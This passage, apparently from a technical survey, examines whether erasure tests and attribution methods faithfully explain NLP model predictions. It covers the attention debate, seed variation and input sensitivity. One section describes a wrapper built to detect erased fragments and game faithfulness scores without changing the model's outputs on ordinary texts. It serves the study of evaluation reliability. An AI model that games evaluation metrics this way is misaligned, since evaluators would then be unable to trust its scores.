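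The model-consistency scores are hard to interpret. Ding and Koehn reason that the small network has a similar decision mechanism to the large one because it learned to mimic it, but this relies on the doubtful half of the model assumption. Another of their results gives some reason to question it. With integrated gradients on the verb dataset, the highest-scoring noun agreed grammatically with the prediction in 80% of cases for the original QRNN and 98% for its smaller version. The smaller network may have relied on different words, or the method may work better on shallower networks, and we can't tell which from the correlation.

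Retraining the same model with different random seeds avoids the need for an imitation. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) did this with a classifier of news articles and found that versions with similar accuracy could have different explanations for the same prediction. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 versions per dataset. They kept the versions whose accuracy did not differ significantly and the texts that all of these versions labelled alike, then correlated each version's attribution with the average of the others.

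When one class of sentences contained "John" and the other contained "James", the attributions agreed almost perfectly. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. An attribution can only score words in the text, so it cannot score a missing name. Some of the disagreement therefore probably comes from the form of the explanation, even if every version relied on "John".

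These experiments do not test the strict form of the model assumption, which concerns models that make the same predictions. Two models can have equal accuracy and agree on a set of chosen texts but still disagree on others.

### Where an erasure test uses each assumption

Jacovi and Goldberg discuss erasure only under the linearity assumption. They treat an attribution as a claim that some parts of the input are more relevant than others, and erasure as a way to check that claim. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that tests which alter the input rest on all three assumptions. Neither paper goes through an erasure test step by step, so the following table reconstructs where each assumption could enter.

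| Step | Assumption | What the tester takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Turning token scores into a set of tokens to erase | Linearity | The tokens with the highest individual scores also matter most as a group |
| Applying the result from the erased text to the original | Prediction | Apart from the missing tokens, the model reasons about both texts in the same way |
| Inferring reasoning from outputs | Model | Models with the same outputs have the same reasoning |

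The linearity assumption matters most when the explanation is an attribution. Assuming that tokens contribute independently justifies erasing the top two together based on their separate scores. A rationale doesn't need this step because it already specifies which tokens to erase, but interactions between the rationale and the rest of the text can still affect the result.

The two main tests rely on different halves of the prediction assumption. A comprehensiveness test relies on the safer half, taking a large fall in confidence as a sign that the model's reasoning changed. The fall alone does not show whether missing evidence or unfamiliar text caused that change. A sufficiency test relies on the riskier half, taking similar confidence on the rationale alone to mean that the model used the same reasoning. Both tests also assume that the shortened text is similar to the original, but a review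 with half its words missing may not be similar in any useful sense.

Lyu and colleagues give a different list of assumptions behind these tests. It includes independence and the assumption that the change in output does not come from nonsensical input. This last assumption corresponds closely to the second row of the table.

An invented example shows why the model assumption matters. Program A reads a review from left to right and outputs "positive" as soon as it finds a word on a list of positive words, or "negative" if it finds none. Program B does the same with the same list, but reads from right to left. The programs therefore agree on every text. Given "A funny film with a superb cast", however, A stops at "funny" and B stops at "superb", so neither reads the word that determined the other's output.

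The rationale "funny" is faithful to A and unfaithful to B, but erasure tests give both programs the same scores. Without "funny", both still output "positive", so the rationale fails the comprehensiveness test. With only "funny", both also output "positive", so it passes the sufficiency test. No choice of words or erasure operator would distinguish the programs, because the scores depend only on outputs, and A and B always give the same output. A tester can ignore the difference between them only by assuming that it does not exist, or by deciding that faithfulness concerns how inputs relate to outputs and not the steps in between.

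### Is strict faithfulness impossible?

Researchers have mostly used the three assumptions to find counterexamples and declare a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect this to work against every method, and they argue as follows:

1. An explanation is an approximation of the model's reasoning.
2. An approximation loses information.
3. By the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two, there will be inputs where the explanation and the reasoning differ.

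They conclude that researchers will probably never find a strictly faithful explanation, which they call a "unicorn". *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) similarly argues that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation can match the original model perfectly only if that model was already interpretable.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a formal version. Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs. If an explanation is less complex than the model by more than a fixed constant, the two must give different outputs for at least one input. Otherwise, the explanation's program would also reproduce the model's outputs, and the model would be less complex than assumed.

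The theorem applies to explanations that could replace the model and produce an output for every input. A rationale such as "The model relied on 'superb' and 'funny'" is only about one review. Rao also shows that an explanation covering only a region of inputs can be much simpler and still accurate there. The theorem guarantees a difference on at least one input, but that could mean one input in a billion.

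The third step of Jacovi and Goldberg's argument is also open to question. An eleven-word review has only 2,048 possible rationales, including the empty one, while the numbers inside a classifier can vary in far more ways. Different reasoning processes must therefore sometimes share a rationale, but that rationale could be true of all of them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a type of "lossy" but exact description, which merges many small variables into a few large ones and still describes the original model accurately. For example, a classifier might count positive and negative words and choose the larger group. The description "three positive words against one negative" omits which words they were, but it is completely correct.

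Losing information therefore makes an explanation incomplete, but not necessarily inaccurate. A better reason for pessimism is that a form of explanation may be unable to express what the model did. The missing "John" and interactions between words are two examples. Jacovi and Goldberg also cite the many published cases where explanation methods failed. These cases support their conclusion as a practical forecast but don't prove it.

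### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to be able to say when a method is faithful enough to be useful, rather than whether it is faithful or not. They suggest grading a method for each model and task, since it might work for the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. They also suggest grading it by region of the input space, down to individual inputs, so that people could rely on some of its explanations even if others are wrong. They leave the definitions to others.

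The consistency results suggest that such distinctions are necessary. SmoothGrad's scores varied greatly between networks, and Loncour and colleagues found that the stability of attributions differed significantly between classifying scientific abstracts and separating news from opinion. It also differed between the news and opinion classes.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two graded measures that apply to single inputs. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive and the explanation is that the review contains "superb".

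- **Consistency** is the share of inputs with the same explanation that get the same prediction. If the method gives this explanation for 50 reviews and the classifier calls 49 of them positive, consistency is 0.98.
- **Sufficiency** is the share of inputs to which the explanation applies that get the same prediction, even if the method explains some of them differently. If 200 reviews contain "superb" and the classifier calls 188 of them positive, sufficiency is 0.94. This is a different quantity from the sufficiency of an erasure test.

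Both measures depend on the texts in use. On a website where reviewers often write "superb" sarcastically, a good classifier would label fewer of the reviews containing that word as positive, and sufficiency would fall although neither the classifier nor the explanation had changed. Dasgupta and colleagues make the same point with an animal recogniser, for which an explanation that ignores marsupials may be good enough in North America but not in Australia.

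These grades are still based on outputs, so an explanation that only repeated the predicted label would have perfect consistency, and programs A and B would get the same grades for the same explanations. Geiger and colleagues' graded approach sets some of the model's internal values to what they would have been for a different input, then measures how often the simplified description correctly predicts the result. This could distinguish A from B, but it requires access to those values and a hypothesis about what they represent.

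Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that nobody can verify an explanation system from examples unless many inputs share the same explanation. This is a problem for rationales, because the same ten words from a long article may never appear together in another text. An erasure test creates the missing examples. Keeping only the rationale produces a new text to which the explanation still applies, though it may look nothing like the texts that the model normally receives.

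## Can models that make the same predictions reason differently?

Two models can agree on every input and still work in different ways. Programs A and B from the previous section always gave the same label but stopped at different words, and erasure tests gave them the same scores. The same thing happens with any two models whose outputs match. Let f and g be models that give the same probability for every possible text. For any text x and rationale R:

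f(x) − f(x without R) = g(x) − g(x without R)

The first terms on each side are equal, and so are the second terms. The same is true of sufficiency. AOPC averages such differences, and decision flips depend on the same outputs, so these measures match too. Testing more texts or adding a random baseline doesn't distinguish the models, because it only produces more outputs on which they agree.

The argument requires both models to receive the same explanation, because an attribution method could explain f and g differently and the two explanations could then score differently. The models must also make the same predictions on whatever the erasure operator produces. Deleting or replacing a word produces another string, but using zero vectors or masking attention changes numbers inside the model. Models that agree on every string might make different predictions after those changes.

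Equal scores are not always a problem. Suppose two programs label a review "one-sided" if it contains praise or a complaint but not both. Program C checks whether the review contains at least one of them, then whether it contains both. Program D checks for praise without a complaint, then for a complaint without praise.

| Review contains | C: either? | C: both? | D: only praise? | D: only a complaint? | Label from C and D |
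|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | No | No | Not one-sided |
| Praise | Yes | No | Yes | No | One-sided |
| A complaint | Yes | No | No | Yes | One-sided |
| Both | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not one-sided |

The intermediate answers differ, but for the review "a superb cast", the rationale "superb" is a fair description of both programs because it leaves out the steps that distinguish them. For A and B, however, the rationale "funny" was true of one program and false of the other. Erasure scores are misleading when models with the same outputs differ in whether the explanation is true of them.

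### Agreement on ordinary texts only

Two trained models rarely agree on every possible string, but they could agree on nearly all the texts people write and differ on the fragments that erasure leaves behind. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately built pairs of models like this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. The title refers to the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

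They started with a BERT classifier and an explanation method, and used the top 10% of tokens as the rationale. They then trained a second BERT model to detect whether a text was complete, a rationale alone, or a text with its rationale removed. For the two kinds of fragment, it also had to identify the class that the original classifier had predicted. A wrapper around the classifier used this detector as follows:

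- For a complete text, it returned the classifier's normal output.
- For a rationale alone, it gave the predicted class a probability of 1.
- For a text without its rationale, it gave that class a probability of 0.

For the earlier invented review with the rationale "superb" and "funny", a wrapper would raise comprehensiveness from 0.55 to 0.95 and improve sufficiency from 0.07 to −0.05. These are the best possible scores for a model whose confidence on the full text is 0.95.

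The table shows the comprehensiveness scores that Hsia and colleagues measured on film reviews and on a set of yes-or-no questions.

| Explanation | Reviews, original | Reviews, wrapped | Questions, original | Questions, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

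Performance on complete texts did not change. On the reviews, F1, a standard measure of classification quality, stayed at 92.4. The random explanations have identical figures on both datasets, including for sufficiency, so one of those rows may be a copying error. Such an error would not affect the results for the other three methods.

Sufficiency changed much less on the reviews. For attention, it went from 0.11 to 0.09 (Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign and report −0.11 and −0.09). It had less room to improve because the original classifier's confidence averaged 85.8% on the rationale alone. On texts without the rationale, the classifier's confidence averaged 77.7%, far above the ideal of zero.

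These results show that a higher score does not necessarily mean a better account of how a model handles ordinary texts. Random words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while the best real method scored 0.38 without it. Anyone comparing scores across models therefore needs to know how those models treat fragments.

The experiment does not refute the model assumption, though. The wrapped and original classifiers give different outputs on erased texts, so the assumption implies that they reason differently, and they do, because the wrapped one has an extra detection step. The scores also describe the outputs correctly. Removing the rationale does change the wrapped model's prediction, so someone who takes faithfulness to be a claim about that effect could accept the score of 0.89. The mistake is to apply the result from the fragment to the complete text, a step that relies on the prediction assumption.

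The experiment also does not show that normal training produces models like this. Hsia and colleagues designed the wrapper to raise the scores and trained a new detector for each explanation method, so their results provide little evidence about comparisons between explanations of a single, unmanipulated classifier.

### The dispute about attention

The same question arose in a 2019 dispute over whether attention weights can explain a model's prediction if the model could have made the same prediction with very different attention weights.

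Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied networks that read a text in both directions, produce a vector for each word, and combine these vectors using attention weights. They kept the trained network and its word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one experiment, they shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. In another, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering.

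One negative film review contained the phrase "what a waste of time". The original attention weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction. For many texts across their datasets, they found very different weights that gave nearly the same output. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few words in those notes are strong evidence of it.

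Jain and Wallace also compared the attention each word received with the effect of deleting that word. On long film reviews, the rank correlation was only about 0.3. It was considerably higher for a simpler network that processed each word separately before combining them. They suspect this is because each word's vector in the more complex network can contain information from the whole text. If so, the vector for "was" may carry information about "waste", and moving attention from one to the other may not change the evidence the model uses.

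Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that nobody had shown a model that would produce the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had bypassed the component that computes attention weights, which is trained together with the rest of the network. They had also searched for alternative weights separately for each text. The long film reviews in their data average 179 tokens, so there are many ways to combine the token vectors into a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

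They therefore trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention. For each text, training minimised this quantity:

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

A larger λ pushes the new model, called an adversary, more strongly toward different attention. The table shows the best-performing adversaries among those whose attention clearly differed. The last column gives the average divergence between the two models' attention weights, which is 0 for identical weights and can reach about 0.69.

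| Dataset | F1, original | F1, adversary | Average difference in predictions | Divergence in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia notes | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

So such models exist, although for most datasets Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had exaggerated how easy it was to change attention without changing predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them by training a simple network that processed each word in isolation and had to use a given set of weights. On long film reviews, its F1 was 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an adversary. The pattern was the same on short reviews, but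 on the anaemia notes the adversary's weights worked as well as the originals.

They concluded that trained attention contains meaningful information about which words matter, but that nobody should treat attention as the one true explanation of a prediction. Jain and Wallace had been more pessimistic, though they acknowledged that several explanations might be plausible and that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the trained attention component.

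According to Jacovi and Goldberg, Jain and Wallace relied on the prediction assumption, because they looked for different explanations of similar decisions on a single text. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption, because they compared two models with similar predictions.

Their adversaries can be interpreted in two ways. If the two models reason alike, their different attention weights cannot both be faithful. If they reason differently, each set of weights might be faithful to its own model, and the model assumption fails. We cannot tell from the predictions which interpretation is correct. The adversary's weights perform poorly in the simple network, which gives some support to the second interpretation, since the adversary may depend on information about neighbouring words contained in its word vectors. But the weights could equally perform poorly because they do not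 accurately reflect what the adversary uses.

How much attention can change without changing the predictions also depends on the task. *Attention is not not Explanation* covered only two-class problems. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training similar adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another did not produce different attention.

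### Similar accuracy, different attributions

Models can also develop different attributions without anyone training them to. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, 2025) applied Loncour and colleagues' retraining procedure to a French classifier that separates news from opinion. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave different word scores across 100 versions with similar accuracy, even on texts that they all labelled the same way.

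In an earlier study of the same task, *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, the 100 most accurate versions had accuracies of 95.4% to 96.6%, but the correlation between their attributions was only about 0.15 for one news text and 0.42 for another. For an article about a parliamentary motion, two versions emphasised punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses, while a third emphasised political actors such as "government" and "European Union".

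Herrewijnen and colleagues cite the 2025 study as evidence against the model assumption. The evidence is suggestive, but similar accuracy is a much weaker condition than identical predictions. Different attributions also do not prove different reasoning, because the attribution method may react to differences in the weights that have no effect on the output. Researchers could better tell whether attributions reflect different reasoning by testing models whose reasons they already know, such as models edited to give the same answer for different reasons.

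Bogaert and colleagues also compared models trained in full with models in which they trained only the final classification layers. For each model, they recorded the seven words ranked most important in a short text. Across 100 versions of the partly trained model, only ten words appeared in the top seven, while most of the text's words appeared there for the fully trained model. The attribution method is deterministic, so the variation must come from differences between the trained networks. This makes it more likely that the models reason differently, but does not establish it.

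The attribution method also affects how stable a model's explanations appear. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, a 2026 position paper on image models, compared three networks that classified chest X-rays almost perfectly. The network with the most stable explanations differed depending on the heatmap method used. Results from relevance propagation alone therefore can't show how much a language model's reasoning varies.

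### Several accounts of one network

A more direct approach is to look inside the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether this yields a single account of how a network works. They trained very small networks on logical functions, including "exactly one of two inputs is true", which programs C and D compute for praise and complaints. Even with a limit on complexity, they counted 56 logical formulas for this function.

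Researchers tested every possible circuit in one network with two hidden layers of three units each. A circuit is a part of the network that connects inputs to the output. They removed everything outside each circuit and checked whether what remained still computed the function. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly, and each could be described as a combination of logical steps in about 536 ways on average.

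They also started from two candidate formulas and looked for places in the network where each could be operating. They tested each match by changing the internal values that supposedly represented a step of the formula and checking whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each formula.

The first of these tests is a sufficiency test applied to parts of a network instead of words. It has the same limitation, since several parts may each be enough to produce the output. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would also require justifying why the other parts were left out.

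The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five units. The number fell as networks learned more functions at once, up to about four, possibly because this left them less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

Having several accounts of one network shows that access to its internal values may not be enough to determine which procedure it follows. Because the accounts all describe the same network, they do not show that two networks with the same predictions reason differently. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are far simpler than language models and that the problem might not occur in the same form at a larger scale.

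### Is input-output behaviour enough?

Some researchers do not expect an attribution to describe a model's procedure. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define it as a way to assign credit for an output to the parts of the input. Since this definition covers only inputs and outputs, they require two networks with equal outputs on all inputs to receive identical attributions, a property they call implementation invariance. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) still treats it as a standard requirement.

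They require this because training can arrive at different weights for the same function, depending on the random starting point, and they do not want explanations to change as a result. Gradients meet the requirement because they depend only on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues found that layer-wise relevance propagation does not, though they examined an earlier version than the one Bogaert and colleagues used. Some of the variation between the French classifiers may therefore be the kind this requirement is meant to exclude.

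Implementation invariance imposes the same requirement as Jacovi and Goldberg's Corollary 1.1, but it follows from the decision to explain only the function and doesn't assume that equal outputs imply equal reasoning. For "A funny film with a superb cast", a correct explanation of the function would be that either "funny" or "superb" is enough for a positive label. This is true of both programs A and B.

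For many purposes, a user needs to know only what a model predicts. For example, someone who wants to know which changes to a text would change its label can get a complete answer from the model's outputs. Méloux and colleagues likewise think it is reasonable to accept several incompatible accounts of a network if each lets people predict or control its behaviour.

The user then can't claim that the model relied on a particular word or followed particular steps. This matters if someone later modifies the model. Suppose an engineer makes both programs faster by letting them read only three words. For "A funny film with a weak cast", program A still finds "funny" and outputs "positive". Program B reads backwards from the end, so it reads "cast", "weak" and "a" and outputs "negative". The two programs agreed on every review before the change, so no one could have predicted this difference from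 an explanation based only on their outputs.

A user who accepts an input-output explanation also has to specify which inputs it covers. Erasure scores are direct evidence about an explanation that covers every string, including fragments. But if the explanation covers only the texts that people write, the wrapper experiment shows that the scores can change enormously while the model's behaviour on those texts stays the same.

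Some decisions require knowing more about a model than its input-output behaviour. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* describes an automated legal judgment with many different explanations. Because the algorithm gives no grounds for choosing between them, presenting just one to the person on trial would be partly arbitrary. A court that used a particular trained model could still ask how that model reached its decision, even if other versions would have reached the same decision differently. Herrewijnen and colleagues want explanations to be judged partly by their usefulness, but they also maintain that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

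## Does a model treat an erased text as it treats the original?

An erasure test runs the model on one text to learn how it handled another. This relies on the prediction assumption, which links similar decisions on similar inputs to similar reasoning. Without it, we can infer little from the output for "A film with a cast and a decent script" about how the model classified "A funny film with a superb cast and a decent script". The inference can be wrong whether or not the output changes.

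| Test | Output | Usual interpretation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Unchanged | The erased words did not matter | They mattered, but the model used other evidence once they were gone |
| Comprehensiveness | Changed | The erased words were the evidence | The remaining text was unlike the training data |
| Sufficiency | Unchanged | The kept words were the evidence | The model gives the fragment the same answer for a different reason |
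| Sufficiency | Changed | The kept words were not enough | They would be enough in a text that resembled the training data |

### When the output stays the same

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested how little of a text a model needs in order to keep its prediction. Their method, input reduction, has three steps:

1. Estimate how much the model's confidence in its prediction would fall without each word.
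2. Remove the word with the smallest estimated fall.
3. Repeat for as long as the prediction stays the same.

They applied it to answering questions about a paragraph or an image, and to judging whether a second sentence follows from a first. They shortened only the question in the question-answering tasks and only the second sentence in the other.

One paragraph described how Nikola Tesla used an investment from John Jacob Astor. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question down to the word "did", and the model gave the same answer with 0.91 confidence. On average, input reduction left 2.27 words of each question about a paragraph, 2.30 words of each question about an image and 1.50 words of each second sentence.

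Feng and colleagues then gave people 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. The model's answers to the shortened versions were still correct, because the procedure never lets the prediction change. People did much worse on most of them:

| Task | People's score, original (%) | People's score, shortened (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Questions about an image | 76.1 | 40.6 |
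| Second sentence follows from the first | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| Second sentence contradicts the first | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| Neither | 55.4 | 52.7 |

In an erasure test, the rationale "did" would have a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is an excellent score, but nobody would conclude that the model chose its answer because of "did". The score would be the same whether the model largely ignored the question and picked a likely phrase from the paragraph, or used the whole question when it had one and produced a default answer when it did not.

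Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because training had never taught these models to lower their confidence when an input did not support any answer. In another example, the paragraph said where two football teams had practised, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Input reduction removed "Broncos" first. Without that word, the question could have been about either team, but the model still gave the Broncos' location with about the same confidence.

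Some of the remnants may contain evidence that people do not recognise. Feng and colleagues gave 150 of the shortened sentences to a network with a different architecture, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. An accident in one network's training would not explain so much agreement. The sentence-pair dataset also has known patterns that let a model predict the label from the second sentence alone. So the fact that remnants confuse people does not prove that a model processes them differently from the original text.

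A clearer case is a network that had to decide whether a sequence contained more 8s than 1s. De Cao and colleagues had evidence that it counted all the 8s and 1s. If a tester keeps one 8 and erases everything else, the network still answers "more 8s", so a single 8 passes the sufficiency test for every sequence with more 8s than 1s. In the supplement to their 2021 paper, Hase and colleagues reply that searching for the smallest sufficient set of tokens is not at fault, and that anyone who wants the tokens the model "used" should define use and search for that instead. They thereby concede that sufficiency does not measure which tokens the model used.

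A faithful explanation can also score poorly because the output doesn't change. Suppose a language model classifies film reviews by their sentiment words, and uses what it has learned about the film only when there are none. If a tester erases "funny" and "superb" from a review of a famous and popular film, the output is still "positive". Comprehensiveness is close to zero even though those two words determined the original prediction.

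Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that large language models may keep predicting a sentiment after a tester removes every sentiment word, because they can draw on internal knowledge. They add that this could count against an explanation that named those words. That would be fair if the model had relied on its internal knowledge from the start, but not if it did so only after the words were removed.

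### When the output changes

Models also react to changes that remove no evidence. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that changing only a prompt's formatting could shift the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 by up to 76 percentage points. More recent models are also sensitive to formatting, though usually less so.

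In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that should not affect the correct answers. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, for three models from 2025. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Stop words are very common words such as "the" and "of".

| Alteration | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B |
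|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words deleted | −4.56 | −8.34 | −5.05 |
| Typos added | −4.28 | −9.32 | −7.54 |
| Runs of extra spaces inserted | −6.49 | −4.50 | −1.47 |
| Five quotation marks at each end | −1.87 | −0.77 | −4.64 |
| Five spaces at each end | +1.46 | +0.83 | −5.41 |

Deleting stop words is a form of erasure that a tester would expect to matter little. Romanou and colleagues used a language model to check 2,400 questions with deleted stop words, typos, or split or merged words. It flagged only five as having lost information needed for the answer, and its judgments agreed with those of human experts 94% of the time. Missing information therefore probably doesn't explain most of the loss in accuracy. The extra spaces are an even cleaner test because they remove nothing, yet they lowered Claude's accuracy more than deleting stop words did.

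Erasure may affect larger models somewhat less. Deleting stop words lowered the score of the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 by 6.84 points and that of the 32-billion version by 5.05. In a separate comparison, asking Claude to reason step by step helped only slightly, reducing its average loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

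Average accuracy also hides changes that cancel out, when some wrong answers become right and some right ones become wrong. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, counted both kinds of change for eight open-weight models. They reworded each problem about 20 times on average and used another language model to check that the correct answer stayed the same. One problem asked for the total thickness of four books. The model Phi-4 solved the original, but when a reworded version also asked about the intermediate steps, it replied that there was not enough information.

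On 500 school mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B answered 94.8% correctly in the original wording, but only 38.0% correctly in every wording. The lower figure doesn't mean that the model often fails any given rewording. A model with an independent 5% chance of failing each of 20 rewordings would get all of them right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). For an erasure test, it matters more how often a single harmless change alters an answer. Across all eight models, rewording turned correct answers into wrong ones least often when it kept the problem's length the same, and more often when it lengthened the problem or shortened it, as deleting words always does.

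These results are consistent with the safer half of the prediction assumption, because if extra spaces change an answer, the model's processing has presumably changed too. But the tester wants to know whether the erased words were evidence, and a change in processing does not establish that.

Whether two inputs are "similar" also depends on how similarity is measured. Romanou and colleagues used a separate model to compare the altered questions with the originals and found an average similarity of 0.962, where 1 means identical. But a typo or a stray space can split a word into completely different tokens. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that the range of inputs that count as similar for a large language model is often narrow, and that even removing a comma can change the output. Unnatural text can also make a model refuse to answer, which would look like a large effect of the erased words,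 regardless of which words they were.

Comparing the score with a random baseline helps only if erasing random words disturbs the text as much as erasing the rationale does. Erasing a verb, for example, is more likely to make a sentence unreadable than erasing "the".

### Lost information or an unfamiliar input?

A fall in performance can therefore come from missing information or from an input unlike the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how much the second cause can matter for images. A network correctly classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour cut its accuracy to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%.

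The remaining tenth of the pixels contained enough information for an accuracy of 63.53%, so missing information cannot explain most of the original network's fall to 0.5%. The share it explains would probably differ for text, because neighbouring words usually don't repeat each other as neighbouring pixels often do.

Hooker and colleagues also made an artificial dataset in which each example had sixteen numbers, only four of which carried information about the label. They erased the twelve uninformative numbers first, following the worst possible ranking. The accuracy of a fixed linear model fell quickly, so a ranking that was completely wrong about the data scored well on the test. A model retrained after each erasure lost no accuracy until they began erasing the informative numbers.

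However, the ranking may not have been so wrong about the fixed model. All sixteen numbers contained the same random noise. A linear model can use the twelve uninformative numbers to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. If the fixed model did this, it depended on all sixteen, and its accuracy fell because erasure removed numbers it used. Retraining shows which numbers a model needs to learn the task rather than which numbers an existing model uses.

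### What the score of a trained model depends on

Hase and colleagues object to Hooker and colleagues' argument on similar grounds. They say that when a single trained model's confidence falls, the cause is unambiguously the tester's replacement of some words. Asking what the model would have done if the erased text had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

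Hase and colleagues still think unfamiliar inputs are a problem, but for another reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned from its data about which words are evidence for a decision. When an input is unlike the training data, the output depends more on other factors. One is the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Another is the model's prior, meaning the tendencies that come from its designers' choices instead of from the data. Hase and colleagues call an explanation "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, if it conveys a different kind of information than people expect, and they apply the same criticism to erasure scores.

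Their single-word classifier was trained on the task without mask tokens. Suppose two versions, trained with different seeds, both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but for the mask token alone, one gives 0.90 and the other 0.20.

| Version | "superb" | Mask token | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Second seed | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Both versions have learned the same thing about "superb", but the word looks unimportant in the first and decisive in the second. The problem affects every word in the dictionary because it comes from one output that the training data did not determine. In the first version, all positive words would seem to matter little and all negative words a great deal.

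This is an extreme case, because an erased review normally still has some words in it, and what the model has learned about them will affect its output. Hase and colleagues point to evidence that random seeds influence models even on familiar inputs, and argue that this influence can be greater on unfamiliar ones. Their experiments measure how unfamiliar erased texts are and how the scores change when the texts become familiar, but not how much of a typical score comes from the seed.

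### Training a model on erased texts

Their remedy, counterfactual training, adds an erased copy of each text to the training data. Each copy keeps the original label and a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens.

Such a copy helps the model learn what the remaining words indicate in the data, even if its label seems wrong because the evidence for it has gone. If "A film with a cast" is left over from positive reviews half the time and from negative ones the other half, the model does best by giving each class a probability of 0.5. That output is closer to what people expect an erasure score to measure. The match is still imperfect, because explanations do not choose words at random. Training on the words that real explanations choose could require up to 1,000 times as many model runs.

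Hase and colleagues first measured how well models handled erased texts. They trained BERT and the related model RoBERTa, with ten seeds each, on a dataset of sentence pairs and a dataset of short film reviews. They then erased a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens with each of five operators. The operator that averages over substitutes often did more than 10 points worse than the best one.

That result is surprising, because substitute words produce the most natural text, but the comparison was uneven. For the other operators, Hase and colleagues erased ten random sets of tokens from each text and took the majority prediction. Ten erasures together leave more of the text visible than one. For substitution they used only one set, because averaging over substitutes was so slow.

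Counterfactual training raised BERT's accuracy on erased sentence pairs by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between operators almost disappeared. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Like the altered photographs, the erased texts evidently contained usable information that the ordinary models had failed to use.

They then measured how this training affected erasure scores. One of their methods for finding rationales, random search, tries up to 1,000 random sets of tokens for each text and keeps the set with the best score. The table gives the average comprehensiveness of these rationales for BERT, in percentage points.

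| Dataset | Ordinary training | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Medical trial reports | 42.8 | 26.5 |
| Fact-checking | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 35.3 | 22.2 |
| Short film reviews | 56.1 | 49.0 |

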